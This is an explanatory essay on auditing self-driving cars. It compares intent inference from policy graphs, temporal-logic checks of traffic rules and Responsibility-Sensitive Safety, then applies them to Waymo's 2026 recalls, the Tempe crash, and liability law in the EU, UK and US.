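The commitment threshold creates a less visible problem, because it can exclude frequent failures from the result. Suppose a car has one chance to brake in each encounter with a pedestrian. It fails to brake in 30 of 100 encounters at medium speed and in nine of ten at high speed. Overall, it fails in 39 of 110 encounters, or 35%. Its intention value for ignoring the pedestrian is 0.3 at medium speed and 0.9 at high speed. With a threshold of 0.5, the auditor attributes the unlawful intention only at high speed, and the result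 omits the 30 failures at medium speed.

Montese (2024), in the master's thesis *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, used the same 830 scenes to compute two simpler quantities that avoid this:

$$P(S_d)=\sum_{s\in S_d}P(s)$$

$$P(A_d\mid S_d)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S_d}P(s)\,P(A_d\mid s)}{P(S_d)}$$

Here $P(S_d)$ is the share of time the car spends in situations where the desire applies, and $P(A_d\mid S_d)$ is how often it then takes an action that fulfils the desire. In the example, $P(A_d\mid S_d)$ is 35%.

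The drivers also seem less inclined to drive unsafely in the thesis. No unsafe desire applied more than 4.1% of the time, and when one did, the drivers were generally less likely to take the matching action than for ordinary desires. The later paper's figure of 85.9% makes them look much more determined to drive unsafely. Changes in the definitions may explain part of the difference, but the threshold probably explains a lot of it, since it keeps only the situations in which the car was likely to drive unsafely.

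The intention value mixes the vehicle's own choices with conditions on the road, and in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese proposes a way to separate them. The *potential intention* is the highest intention value the vehicle could attain if it chose every action to achieve the goal. In the earlier example, the intention value was 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the car's choices do not affect whether a pedestrian appears, the potential intention is 0.7. Dividing 0.56 by 0.7 gives the 80% braking rate, which is the part the car controlled. Montese presents this as ongoing work and has no results yet.

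None of these averages can prove or rule out a particular offence, such as running a stop sign, because a violation happens at one place and time and the graph pools the recordings of two cars and their drivers. Proving that offence requires showing where the sign was and how the car moved. The intention then adds nothing, because the ordinary rule is to stop, whatever the driver had in mind. A car with a value of 0.9 for ignoring a sign has broken no rule if it then stops. The California notice of noncompliance likewise starts from what a police officer saw.

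### Is intent critical to an audit?

Montese and colleagues nevertheless write that intent plays a "critical role" in auditing regulated behaviour and assigning accountability after incidents. To support the claim that intent-based explanations are legally useful, they cite *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness*, a preprint that several of them co-wrote.

The preprint focuses instead on trust. It argues that people will rely on an opaque system more readily if they can understand and anticipate what it does, and that goals are a compact way to explain long sequences of actions. It then connects intentions to human values with the example of a vehicle that doesn't slow down enough in a busy area, apparently putting speed ahead of safety. Recognising this intention matters because the vehicle's priorities may conflict with those of the people around it. The preprint does suggest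 that talking about beliefs and desires should make it easier to check a system against ethical constraints, but it doesn't analyse traffic law, what an auditor has to establish, or how anyone assigns liability.

One of its arguments counts against using intentions in an audit. According to the preprint, people may reinterpret the same observed behaviour depending on their culture, values and needs. This is harmless when a passenger wants to understand a ride, but it is a defect in a compliance test, because two inspectors with the same recording should reach the same verdict.

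The claim is more convincing if "critical" is replaced with "useful". An inspector does not need to refer to a vehicle's goals to find out whether it stopped. But describing behaviour in terms of goals may help the inspector notice that a dozen small events are related, or explain to a legislator what is wrong with them.

### Where an intent audit could help

The best argument for the method is that an outsider can apply it without access to the vehicle's software. A regulator could use the same definitions on two manufacturers' vehicles, on two versions of one manufacturer's software, or on human drivers. The nuScenes results could serve as a crude human baseline. If expert drivers appear to ignore stop signs 3.2% of the time under these definitions, a robotaxi with a similar score on similar scenes is probably no worse at obeying them. The regulator would still need recordings of the vehicle's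 motion, labels for everything around it and a detailed map, and the manufacturer may hold much of this data.

The method is also better suited to assessing a vehicle's habits than single events. An officer who sees one rolling stop may dismiss it as trivial. A policy graph built from thousands of approaches to stop signs would show how often the vehicle stops completely, and whether that changes with speed, a crosswalk or a planned turn, as long as the analyst includes those features and defines stopping properly.

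Inferred intentions can also reduce the amount of video someone has to watch. In nuScenes, the periods with an unsafe intention total about 17 minutes out of 4.6 hours. An investigator could start there, then check moments when a strong lawful intention suddenly drops, which might include near misses in which nobody broke a rule. How well this works is unknown. Montese and colleagues compared the plot with the video for scene 1084, but for stop signs and pedestrians they list possible explanations without reporting what the recordings show. Reviewing those 17 minutes and a random sample of the rest would show how many of the flagged moments were real violations and how many violations the method missed.

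The incidents in which Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses would be a good test case. An analyst could define a desire to stop for such a bus, build one graph from journeys before the recall and another from journeys after it, and compare how often the vehicles stopped in each kind of situation. If the failures persisted mainly in, say, the lane furthest from the bus, engineers would know which recordings to replay first, but they would still have to examine the software to find the cause.

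## Can driving be checked against traffic rules without an explanation?

The main alternative to an intent audit is to write the traffic rule as a formula and have a program check it against the car's recorded trajectory (its position and speed over time). The result depends only on the formula and the recording, so inspectors who agree on both will get the same result.

### A stop sign as a formula

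Many traffic rules concern order and timing, such as stopping before crossing a line. Researchers write these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "at some point" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this work and describes several versions of temporal logic. Linear temporal logic expresses the order of events, metric temporal logic adds time limits, and signal temporal logic works directly on measured quantities such as speed.

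Under rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, a driver who reaches a stop sign and a solid white line must halt before crossing the line, then wait for a safe gap. One way to write the first half is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{cross}\rightarrow \mathbf{O}_{[0,10]}(\text{at line}\wedge v\le 0.1)\big)$$

Under this formula, whenever the car crosses the line, it must have stood still just behind it within the previous ten seconds. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment of the recording", and $\mathbf{O}_{[0,10]}$ means "at some moment in the last ten seconds". "Cross" is true when the front of the car passes the line, and "at line" is true when the front is less than, say, 2 metres short of it. The speed $v$ is in metres per second, and a speed of 0.1 or less counts as standing still because sensors rarely give exactly zero.

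The program finds each crossing and checks the preceding ten seconds for a stop. A driver who stops and then pulls away passes, while one who slows to 1.2 m/s and rolls over the line fails, although the nuScenes audit would have counted the braking as lawful. Each crossing gets one result, so dividing failures by crossings gives the violation rate, which the audit could not provide.

None of the three numbers in this formula comes from the Highway Code. A driver who stops 3 metres short of the line and then edges over it fails under a 2-metre limit but passes under a 5-metre one. Manas and colleagues describe one project in which legal experts check whether such thresholds are defensible. The second half of the rule is even harder, because someone has to decide how many seconds make a gap safe.

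### How far from the limit

Signal temporal logic can also measure by how much a car kept or broke a rule. For a speed limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the margin is the smallest gap between the limit and the car's speed at any moment:

$$\text{margin}=\min_t\,\big(13.9-v(t)\big)$$

Suppose the speed limit is 13.9 m/s and a car's recorded speeds are 13.2, 14.4 and 13.6 m/s. The margins below the limit are 0.7, −0.5 and 0.3 m/s. The lowest is −0.5, so the car broke the limit by 0.5 m/s, or 1.8 km/h. An auditor who checked only the average speed, about 13.7 m/s, would have missed the offence.

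For a rule that requires something to happen at some moment, such as stopping at a stop line, the program takes the best value instead of the worst. If a car's lowest speed near the line was 1.2 m/s, it missed the required 0.1 m/s by 1.1 m/s. A car that drove through at a steady 12 m/s missed it by 11.9 m/s. An inspector could use these margins to deal with the second car first. Manas and colleagues also see margins as useful for loosely worded rules, such as keeping a "sufficient" distance.

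But a margin of −0.5 m/s proves little if the speed measurement could be off by 0.6 m/s. Margins also don't show whether driving 0.5 m/s over the speed limit is worse than crossing a lane marking by 0.5 m, because the two are in different units.

### From proofs to monitors

Accountability was one of the original reasons for this research. Rizaldi and Althoff's *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) proposed making traffic rules precise enough for a machine to check whether an AV had complied with them. With colleagues, they later wrote several rules in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and verified results about keeping a safe distance. Such a proof guarantees that a vehicle following the rules will avoid certain outcomes, but only if its assumptions about the vehicle and the road hold.

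Later teams covered more of the law. According to Manas and colleagues, Maierhofer and colleagues translated German and international rules on following distance and overtaking into temporal logic, then added rules on right of way and traffic lights at intersections. Two projects from autumn 2026 still cite Rizaldi and Althoff. *MakSafe* (2026) is a framework for specifying road safety rules and checking compliance, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into the programming language Prolog. Encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work that researchers usually start with part of one. A car that passes the check may therefore still have broken rules that were not encoded.

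A program can run these checks after a journey or during it. In *Online Legal Driving Behavior Monitoring for Self-driving Vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor they built for use during driving. It checks each rule only in situations that trigger it, which saves computing time. Where Chinese traffic law gives no number, the team chose a threshold based on how people drive. They tested the monitor on recordings of Chinese drivers and on a real vehicle, and found that it could detect violations in real time.

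Taking thresholds from human driving fills gaps in the law, but it risks making common bad habits the standard. If most drivers follow too closely, a threshold based on their behaviour will let autonomous vehicles do the same.

### Rules with exceptions

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded the Highway Code's rules on junctions (rules 170 to 183) in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a lawyer can read and software can translate into Prolog, so that a program can apply the rules. They tried the encoded rules in a simulation with three roads and two intersections.

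In the simulation, programs called monitors record possible violations, and others called validators determine whether each is punishable or falls under an exception. For example, a monitor could record an ambulance passing a red light, as it would a car, and a validator could then check whether the ambulance was answering an emergency call. Monitoring requires only the behaviour and the rule, while validation requires information about the circumstances and sometimes the reason for the action.

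Prolog can also list the rules and facts that led to a conclusion. Sartor and colleagues suggest that after an accident, investigators could use this list to learn why a vehicle acted as it did. That would work for their simulated cars, which check the rules before acting. For a car whose path comes from a neural network, the list would show only why the program classified the action as a violation. The simulation also assumes that all sensor readings are correct, so it does not test what happens when they are wrong.

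### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some researchers have tried to calculate blame as well as compliance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For one car following another, RSS defines the minimum safe distance as

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{gentle}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{hard}}}$$

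or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes hard while the rear car keeps accelerating at rate $a$ until it responds, then brakes only gently.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s². During its response time, the rear car covers 7.75 m and speeds up to 16 m/s. It then needs another 32 m to stop, while the front car stops in about 14.1 m. The safe distance is therefore

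$$7.75+32-14.06\approx 25.7\text{ m}$$

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has half a second to start braking at 4 m/s² or more. If it fails to do so and hits the front car, it is normally at fault under RSS. If another vehicle caused the danger by cutting in too closely, that vehicle is at fault instead. Other rules cover right of way and places with limited visibility. All of these rules can be applied without knowing the intent behind either vehicle's actions.

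But a car can breach the formula without being legally at fault. One reason is that the result depends heavily on the chosen parameters. With gentle braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the safe distance drops to 15.0 m. With a response time of 1 s and the original braking rate, it rises to 38.1 m. The same car following at 20 m, driven in the same way, would therefore be in breach only under the second set of parameters. The IEEE 2846 standard addresses which assumptions about other road users a safety model should make explicit.

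A breach may also be unrelated to the crash. If a car follows at 24 m and a third vehicle hits it from the side, the short gap may be irrelevant. Sartor and colleagues explain that negligence requires the careless act to have caused the harm.

A car can also keep the safe distance and still hit the car in front. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it can stop far more abruptly than braking at 8 m/s² would allow. The rear car needs 39.75 m to stop with gentle braking, so it could hit the front car even if it kept the safe distance of 25.7 m. A court might still ask whether the rear car should have braked harder or detected the lorry sooner.

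The calculation is also reliable only if the vehicle's data about its surroundings is accurate. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software at times treated Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle travelling along the next lane. An RSS check based on that data might have found no danger ahead. Investigators would need to repeat the calculation using her actual position, then find out why the software placed her elsewhere.

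### Vague duties and conflicting rules

The Highway Code marks its legal requirements with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", and breaking one is an offence. Most of the other junction rules describe what a good driver should do, in phrases such as "take extra care". Sartor and colleagues point out that people know how to interpret these phrases, but a program may need additional common-sense rules. Slowing down near a school may count as extra care at 3 p.m. and be unnecessary at midnight. An engineer can write formulas for both cases, but every new situation requires another judgement about what counts as care.

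Rules can also conflict. A driver may have to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, and a simple check would report that as a violation. Manas and colleagues describe one solution, a *rulebook* that ranks rules by importance so that a vehicle may break a lower one to satisfy a higher one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the same idea to planning the vehicle's path, minimising violations in order of priority.

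An auditor would need a ranking of the traffic rules by priority as well as the rules themselves, and legislators rarely provide one. If the manufacturer chooses the ranking, the auditor can check whether the vehicle followed it, but that wouldn't establish whether the ranking was lawful.

### Waymo on California's freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The state's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all California freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it restricted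 freeway driving in its other markets.

The rule against entering a closed lane is easy to write:

$$\mathbf{G}(\neg\,\text{in closed lane})$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not". Applying the formula requires the car's position and the boundaries of the closure. The boundaries are harder to obtain because a road crew may put out cones for a single night, whereas a stop sign may stay on a map for years. If a monitor relies on the car's perception, it will miss the violation when the car fails to detect the cones. Using video or the road agency's closure records would avoid this problem.

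The DMV could act without knowing why each car had entered because it had evidence of repeated incursions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV also cited similar incidents on 18 May, which were followed by restrictions and corrective measures.

Waymo had already offered an explanation for the May incidents. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes seven vehicles driving between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. It says the software may have been "inappropriately prioritizing" the need to avoid other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

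The first cause is a conflict between goals, and the second is a failure of perception. From outside, both could look like a car passing between cones into a closed lane. An investigator could not tell them apart using a policy graph built only from the cars' movements and accurate labels of the road. Waymo had access to the internal records but did not say which cause applied to which car.

The difference matters for deciding whether an exception applied. A driver who enters a closed lane to avoid a crash may have a good excuse. A car that prioritised avoiding another hazard might have one too, depending on how real and serious the hazard was. However, by using the word "inappropriately", Waymo concedes that the software's priorities were wrong. A car that never recognised the construction zone was not making a justified exception, because it had not identified the rule it was breaking.

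The explanation also matters for the repair. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. All the affected vehicles had the update by 29 June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles and had no final fix at the end of November, so Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways. The first explanation may have been incomplete, the repair may have been inadequate, or the later incidents may have had other causes. Counting violations shows that the problem persisted, but not which of these was the reason.

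### Police signals and school buses

The incident with the Highway Patrol involved a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across a freeway to hold back the vehicles behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. There may be no sign or marked boundary for a program to check. An engineer can easily write a rule to obey police directions, but the software must still recognise that a weaving patrol car is directing traffic to stay behind it.

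Timing can cause trouble even when the signal is clear. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A suitable rule for a car that an officer has stopped would be

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{held}\rightarrow(v\le 0.1\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{released})\big)$$

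"Held" is true when the car has stopped on an officer's signal, and $\mathbf{W}$ means the car must stay stopped until the officer releases it, however long that takes. The rule still applies if a lorry hides the officer, so the car has to remember the signal after losing sight of the officer.

Stopping for a school bus requires the same kind of rule. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then moved on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A formula requiring only a stop would have passed any car that stopped completely before moving on.

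### What regulators ask for

In *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) proposed combining compliance tests with explanations. In their hypothetical example, an AV and another car collide while both are turning left at an intersection without signals. The AV has recorded its action, a justification and an estimate of the remaining risk. The researchers argue that this record would help investigators decide who was at fault. However, the justification would help only if it was true, and investigators would still need to know where both cars were and who had priority.

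They also overstate ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, by interpreting it as requiring a self-driving car to give intelligible reasons for its decisions. The standard requires the manufacturer to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe from hazards caused by electronic malfunctions. It does not require the car to explain individual manoeuvres, and it is not a test of compliance with traffic law.

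Regulators ask for more direct evidence about traffic rules. The United Nations rules of June 2026, for example, rely on tests and on monitoring after deployment. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines driving "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Someone must therefore estimate how often a manufacturer's vehicles will break a rule and decide whether that is acceptable, but the manufacturer does not have to prove that they never will. Temporal-logic checks are well suited to producing this estimate if the recordings are representative.

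In the US, a manufacturer that has found a safety defect describes it and its remedy in a federal recall report. In its report for the July 2026 recall, Waymo left the separate field for the cause blank but gave the two possible causes elsewhere. To get California's freeway restriction lifted, the company must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. A test record could show that its cars now stay out of closed lanes in the situations tested, but Waymo would also need a correct account of the earlier failures to know which situations to test.

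## What must be proved in a liability case, and does the vehicle's intention matter?

A regulator can act just because a robotaxi drove into a closed lane, but a person the robotaxi injured there must prove more to get compensation. How much more depends on the kind of claim.

In *negligence*, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. In *product liability*, the claimant must prove a defect in the product instead of duty and breach, so a company can be liable for a car that it designed with great care. Some countries also impose *strict liability* on the keeper or user of a vehicle. The claimant then needs to prove only causation and damage.

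*A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* (Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger) argues that an explanation is useful in a liability case only if it bears on a fact the claimant has to prove. It takes this principle from Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell's conference paper *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation*. Dela Cruz (2022), in *ACM FAccT 2022*, describes that conference paper as a set of technical and legal strategies for overcoming opacity in court. Applied to AVs, the principle gives roughly the following results.

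| Element | What the claimant must show | Explanation that helps | Beside the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant had to take care not to injure people like the claimant | Who designed, ran or supervised the vehicle | Why the car acted as it did |
| Breach | The defendant took less care than was reasonable | How the company tested for the risk, and what it told users | The car's goal |
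| Defect | The car was less safe than it should have been | How often such cars fail in that situation, and what another design would have done | How careful the company was, in a pure defect claim |
| Causation | The breach or defect led to the injury | What would have happened without it | The car's goal |
| Damage | The claimant suffered a loss the law compensates | Medical and repair evidence | Any account of the driving |

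### Duty and breach

Duty is seldom in dispute when a car hits someone. Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock (2022), in *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?*, trace the manufacturer's duty to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a British case about a woman who found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. In their view, the bottler was at fault because his bottling process was unsafe, even though he wasn't expected to predict how snails behave. (The case in fact settled before any court heard evidence about the snail.) By the same reasoning, an AV developer doesn't have to foresee every manoeuvre, but it must test, audit and monitor its system adequately.

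Breach therefore depends on what people did, and an explanation of the software helps when it traces the software's behavior to one of their decisions. In the Tempe crash, for example, the software's loss of Elaine Herzberg's movement history becomes evidence of negligence if Uber's engineers knew about the rule that erased it, or would have found the rule with ordinary testing, and could have fixed it at reasonable cost. The one-second braking delay is easier to trace to people because Uber chose it deliberately, and a court could judge that choice without understanding how neural networks work.

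Input attribution can play a similar supporting role. Snoswell and colleagues describe a well-known image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because it relied on the snow in the background. If a heatmap showed that a pedestrian detector relied on crosswalk markings, the claimant's lawyer would ask whether the company had ever tested it on people crossing elsewhere, which the test records would show. Buiten and colleagues cite an engineering standard, IEEE P7001, which recommends that people involved in litigation get such records, including risk assessments and audit trails.

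They also distinguish explanations of the crash from *second-order explanations*, which concern what the company told people before or during the drive. To decide whether a user was careless, a court may need to know when the user could rely on the system, what information they had, and whether they could override it. In the Tempe case, it might have asked whether Uber told the operator that the software would hold back braking for a second without alerting her. If Uber had not told her, that would have counted against the company, but it would hardly have excused her for looking at her phone.

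With a driverless robotaxi, there is usually no user to blame, but what the company told regulators and certifiers still matters. Suppose a company assured a regulator that its cars recognised construction zones at night, while its own logs recorded repeated failures. The claimant could use the discrepancy to show what the company knew.

### Defect

US courts recognise manufacturing defects, such as a sensor that leaves the factory broken; design defects, which are flaws in the plan used for every car; and warning defects, which are missing or inadequate instructions. For design defects, many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. California also allows a claimant to show that the design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

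Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), expect AV manufacturers to face claims even over crashes that their cars did not start. Because an AV can detect more than a person can, a claimant can nearly always argue that it should have avoided the collision. In Tempe, for example, they say a human driver would probably have hit Herzberg too, but the car's lidar detected her early enough to stop. Their claim about the human driver is doubtful, given what the NTSB found about an attentive operator, but the example still raises the question of which standard a court should apply. Evidence about the road, the light and the car's movements may be enough to decide the case if the court compares the car with a careful human driver, but someone has to examine the software if the court compares it with a better design.

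Buiten and colleagues add that courts may want the failure rate of the whole fleet, broken down by situation. A policy graph could supply this as a braking rate, such as how often the vehicles brake for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Calling that rate an intention would not help prove a defect.

They also suggest that courts might treat a design as defective if a reasonable, more explainable alternative existed. This makes sense where the missing explanation contributed to the harm, as when a car fails to tell its user to take over. It is less convincing for other crashes, such as one in which a more transparent car would have braked at the same moment. In that case, the opacity made the claim harder to prove but did not cause the harm.

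### Causation and damage

English law generally allows a claimant to recover a loss only if the breach caused it (DLA Piper, 2024). In a crash involving an AV, the claimant must usually prove both that the defect affected what the car did and that what the car did affected the injury.

A rough calculation for Tempe shows how the second link works. At 43.8 mph, or 19.6 m/s, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs

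$$\frac{19.6^2}{2\times 7}\approx 27.4\text{ m}$$

to stop. When the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 51 m away. If it had predicted her path correctly and braked fully at once, it would have stopped well short of her. At 1.2 seconds, when the software did recognise the emergency, the car was about 23.5 m away. Immediate full braking would then have left an impact speed of

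$$\sqrt{19.6^2-2\times 7\times 23.5}\approx 7.4\text{ m/s}$$

or about 17 mph. On these assumptions, the wrong predictions could account for the collision itself, while the one-second delay made it worse. A claimant relying only on the delay would need medical evidence that Herzberg would have survived a slower impact.

The first link is harder to prove, because someone would have to show that the software would have predicted her path correctly if it had kept her history. Buiten and colleagues see promise in counterfactual explanations for this purpose but warn that current techniques do not reliably separate causation from correlation. The car's goal is irrelevant to both links.

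A crash can also have several legal causes. According to Buiten and colleagues, the question is whether a breach *materially contributed* to the event, so the operator's inattention would not automatically clear Uber.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's main text on product liability is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Vehicles already on the road stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. However, according to DataGuidance, a substantial modification through a software update counts as a new release at the time of the change, so a large enough update could presumably bring an older car under the new rules.

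Under the new Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any recall. If a European court heard a case like those that led to Waymo's July 2026 recall, the recall and the company's account of its possible causes would be relevant. A later improvement alone does not make the earlier version defective.

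Software counts as a product, and a recital in the European Union text treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that builds a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a robotaxi firm cannot escape liability by arguing that it never sells its cars. Component makers can be liable too, as can importers when the manufacturer is outside the EU. Another driver's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, but the victim's own fault may.

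The claimant must still prove defect, damage and causation, but several presumptions make this easier. A court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it had to disclose;
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

A traffic rule is not automatically a product safety requirement, so a failed check against the traffic code would not always trigger the second presumption. It might if vehicle approval rules required the car to obey that part of the code.

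Once a defect is established, the court must also presume causation if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. DataGuidance notes that claimants don't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish this difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, so it will often be the party that most needs a good explanation.

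The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have allowed courts, under certain conditions, to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. Buiten and colleagues wrote while the proposal was pending. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Each country's law therefore still governs fault claims.

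Britain relies first on insurance. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) explains that, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by an automated vehicle that was driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and a technical explanation is likely to matter more in that dispute than in the victim's claim.

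The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes companies answerable to the government. Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which is generally responsible for ensuring that it keeps driving safely and legally. For journeys with nobody in charge, a licensed operator can be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. The government may suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, without first establishing why. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can also order redress for road users who suffer loss or "annoyance" because a company failed to meet a requirement.

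Much of this scheme is not yet in operation. According to Carrilho's summary, updated in September 2026, the government aims to implement it fully in 2027.

In the US, crash liability is mostly a matter of state law, much of which comes from court decisions. Statutes on AVs often settle narrower questions. A 2017 Texas law, for example, made the owner of the automated driving system the vehicle's operator solely for judging compliance with traffic law. At levels 4 and 5, Marchant and Bazzi expect disputes to concern the vehicle's responsibility rather than the operator's. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, find that US claimants in AI cases generally focus on how a company built, tested and marketed its system, and on the safeguards it left out, none of which requires showing what the vehicle intended.

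### Whose intention?

There is still a serious case for asking about a vehicle's intention, because the law treats a deliberate injury as worse than a careless one, even when the victim's wounds are identical. A driver who kills someone deliberately may be guilty of murder, while one who kills someone by failing to look may be guilty of a lesser offence or none. In US civil cases, juries can add punitive damages for malicious conduct or conscious disregard for safety.

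A similar distinction seems to apply to designs. Suppose two cars pass a cyclist with 30 cm to spare. The first misjudged the distance. The second measured it correctly, but its planner gives so little weight to cyclists' safety that it passes closely whenever that saves time. The second car will probably do it again wherever the road is narrow, and either someone chose that weighting or nobody checked what training had produced. Most people would think worse of the company that made the second car.

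Inferring a system's purpose from its behaviour can also reveal what its designers intended. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, researchers found that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests. Investigators later traced the difference to software that recognised the tests and reduced emissions during them. People had designed the software to do this, and prosecutors charged some of them.

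But this example also shows why the vehicle's own intention has no independent legal role. The cars broke no law by having a purpose, but that purpose was important because it led to the engineers and managers. In the cyclist example, too, a claimant could prove a design defect by showing the weighting and a safer alternative, and could seek punitive damages by showing that the company knew about the risk. "Intention" is a convenient label for the weighting, but no court has to find that the car intended anything.

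The law has no place for a finding about the vehicle's intention. A car is not a legal person, cannot pay damages, and has no mind for a court to examine. The circumstances the EU Directive lists for judging a defect include design, foreseeable use and recalls, but not the product's intention in a particular manoeuvre. In the abstract of *Untangling AI Liability*, which appears on LexBlog, Abraham and Sharkey argue that tort law can handle many AI cases, including those about self-driving cars, because much of it does not depend on anyone's "state of mind" or on how the AI reached a decision.

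An inferred intention could mislead a jury. Marchant and Bazzi predict that jurors will be particularly harsh on exotic AI technology. If jurors heard that the Tempe car "intended" to ignore Herzberg, they might be even harsher on the company, though its actual failing was bad object tracking. The same language could instead help a company if jurors began to blame the car.

The intentions that can increase an award are those of people and companies, not vehicles. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. About $200 million of that was punitive damages for Tesla's conduct. The car was only partly automated, and the jury assigned most of the responsibility to its driver.

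Criminal law depends on mental states more than any other branch of law, but there too the defendant is a person or a company. Singh and Singh describe three models from the academic literature. In the first, a person uses the AI as an instrument. In the second, a person is liable because the crime was a natural and probable consequence of how they built or used the AI. In the third, the AI itself is guilty. Only the third would require courts to establish the machine's intention, and it assumes that the machine is a moral agent, which no court has found a car to be.

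After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Under the British Act, a person in a position to take control of an authorised car that is driving itself is a *user-in-charge* and is immune from offences arising from how the car drives. After that role ends, the person must generally drive as a careful and competent driver would. The car's demand to take over must be perceptible and leave enough time to respond. In a prosecution over a failed handover, the second-order explanation of what the car signalled to the person, and when, could decide the case.

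### When the company says nobody can know

The trade magazine CLM describes a hypothetical case in which a self-driving car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. The manufacturer's engineers can reconstruct what the system did but not explain why, because the decision depended on millions of learned connections. Buiten and colleagues think that courts should not accept "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know" as a defence, and that the producer should have to explain how it dealt with the system's unpredictability before putting the car on the road.

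This is a good reply, because the claim does not depend on the company knowing why the car ran the light. In negligence, the issue is whether the company tested the car at red lights and what it did about failures. Under the new EU Directive, running the light may well count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the court presumes a defect. The Directive does have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. But a company can discover that its cars run red lights by observing them, without knowing which connections are responsible.

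A defect is harder to prove in less obvious cases. Suppose an AV brakes half a second late for a cyclist who emerges from behind a van. There may be no obvious malfunction, and a careful human might have done no better. The claimant then needs evidence that a defect was at least likely, and that evidence may exist only inside the software. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) concludes that opacity will probably remain one of the most serious obstacles to proving causation, whether the claim rests on fault or on defect.

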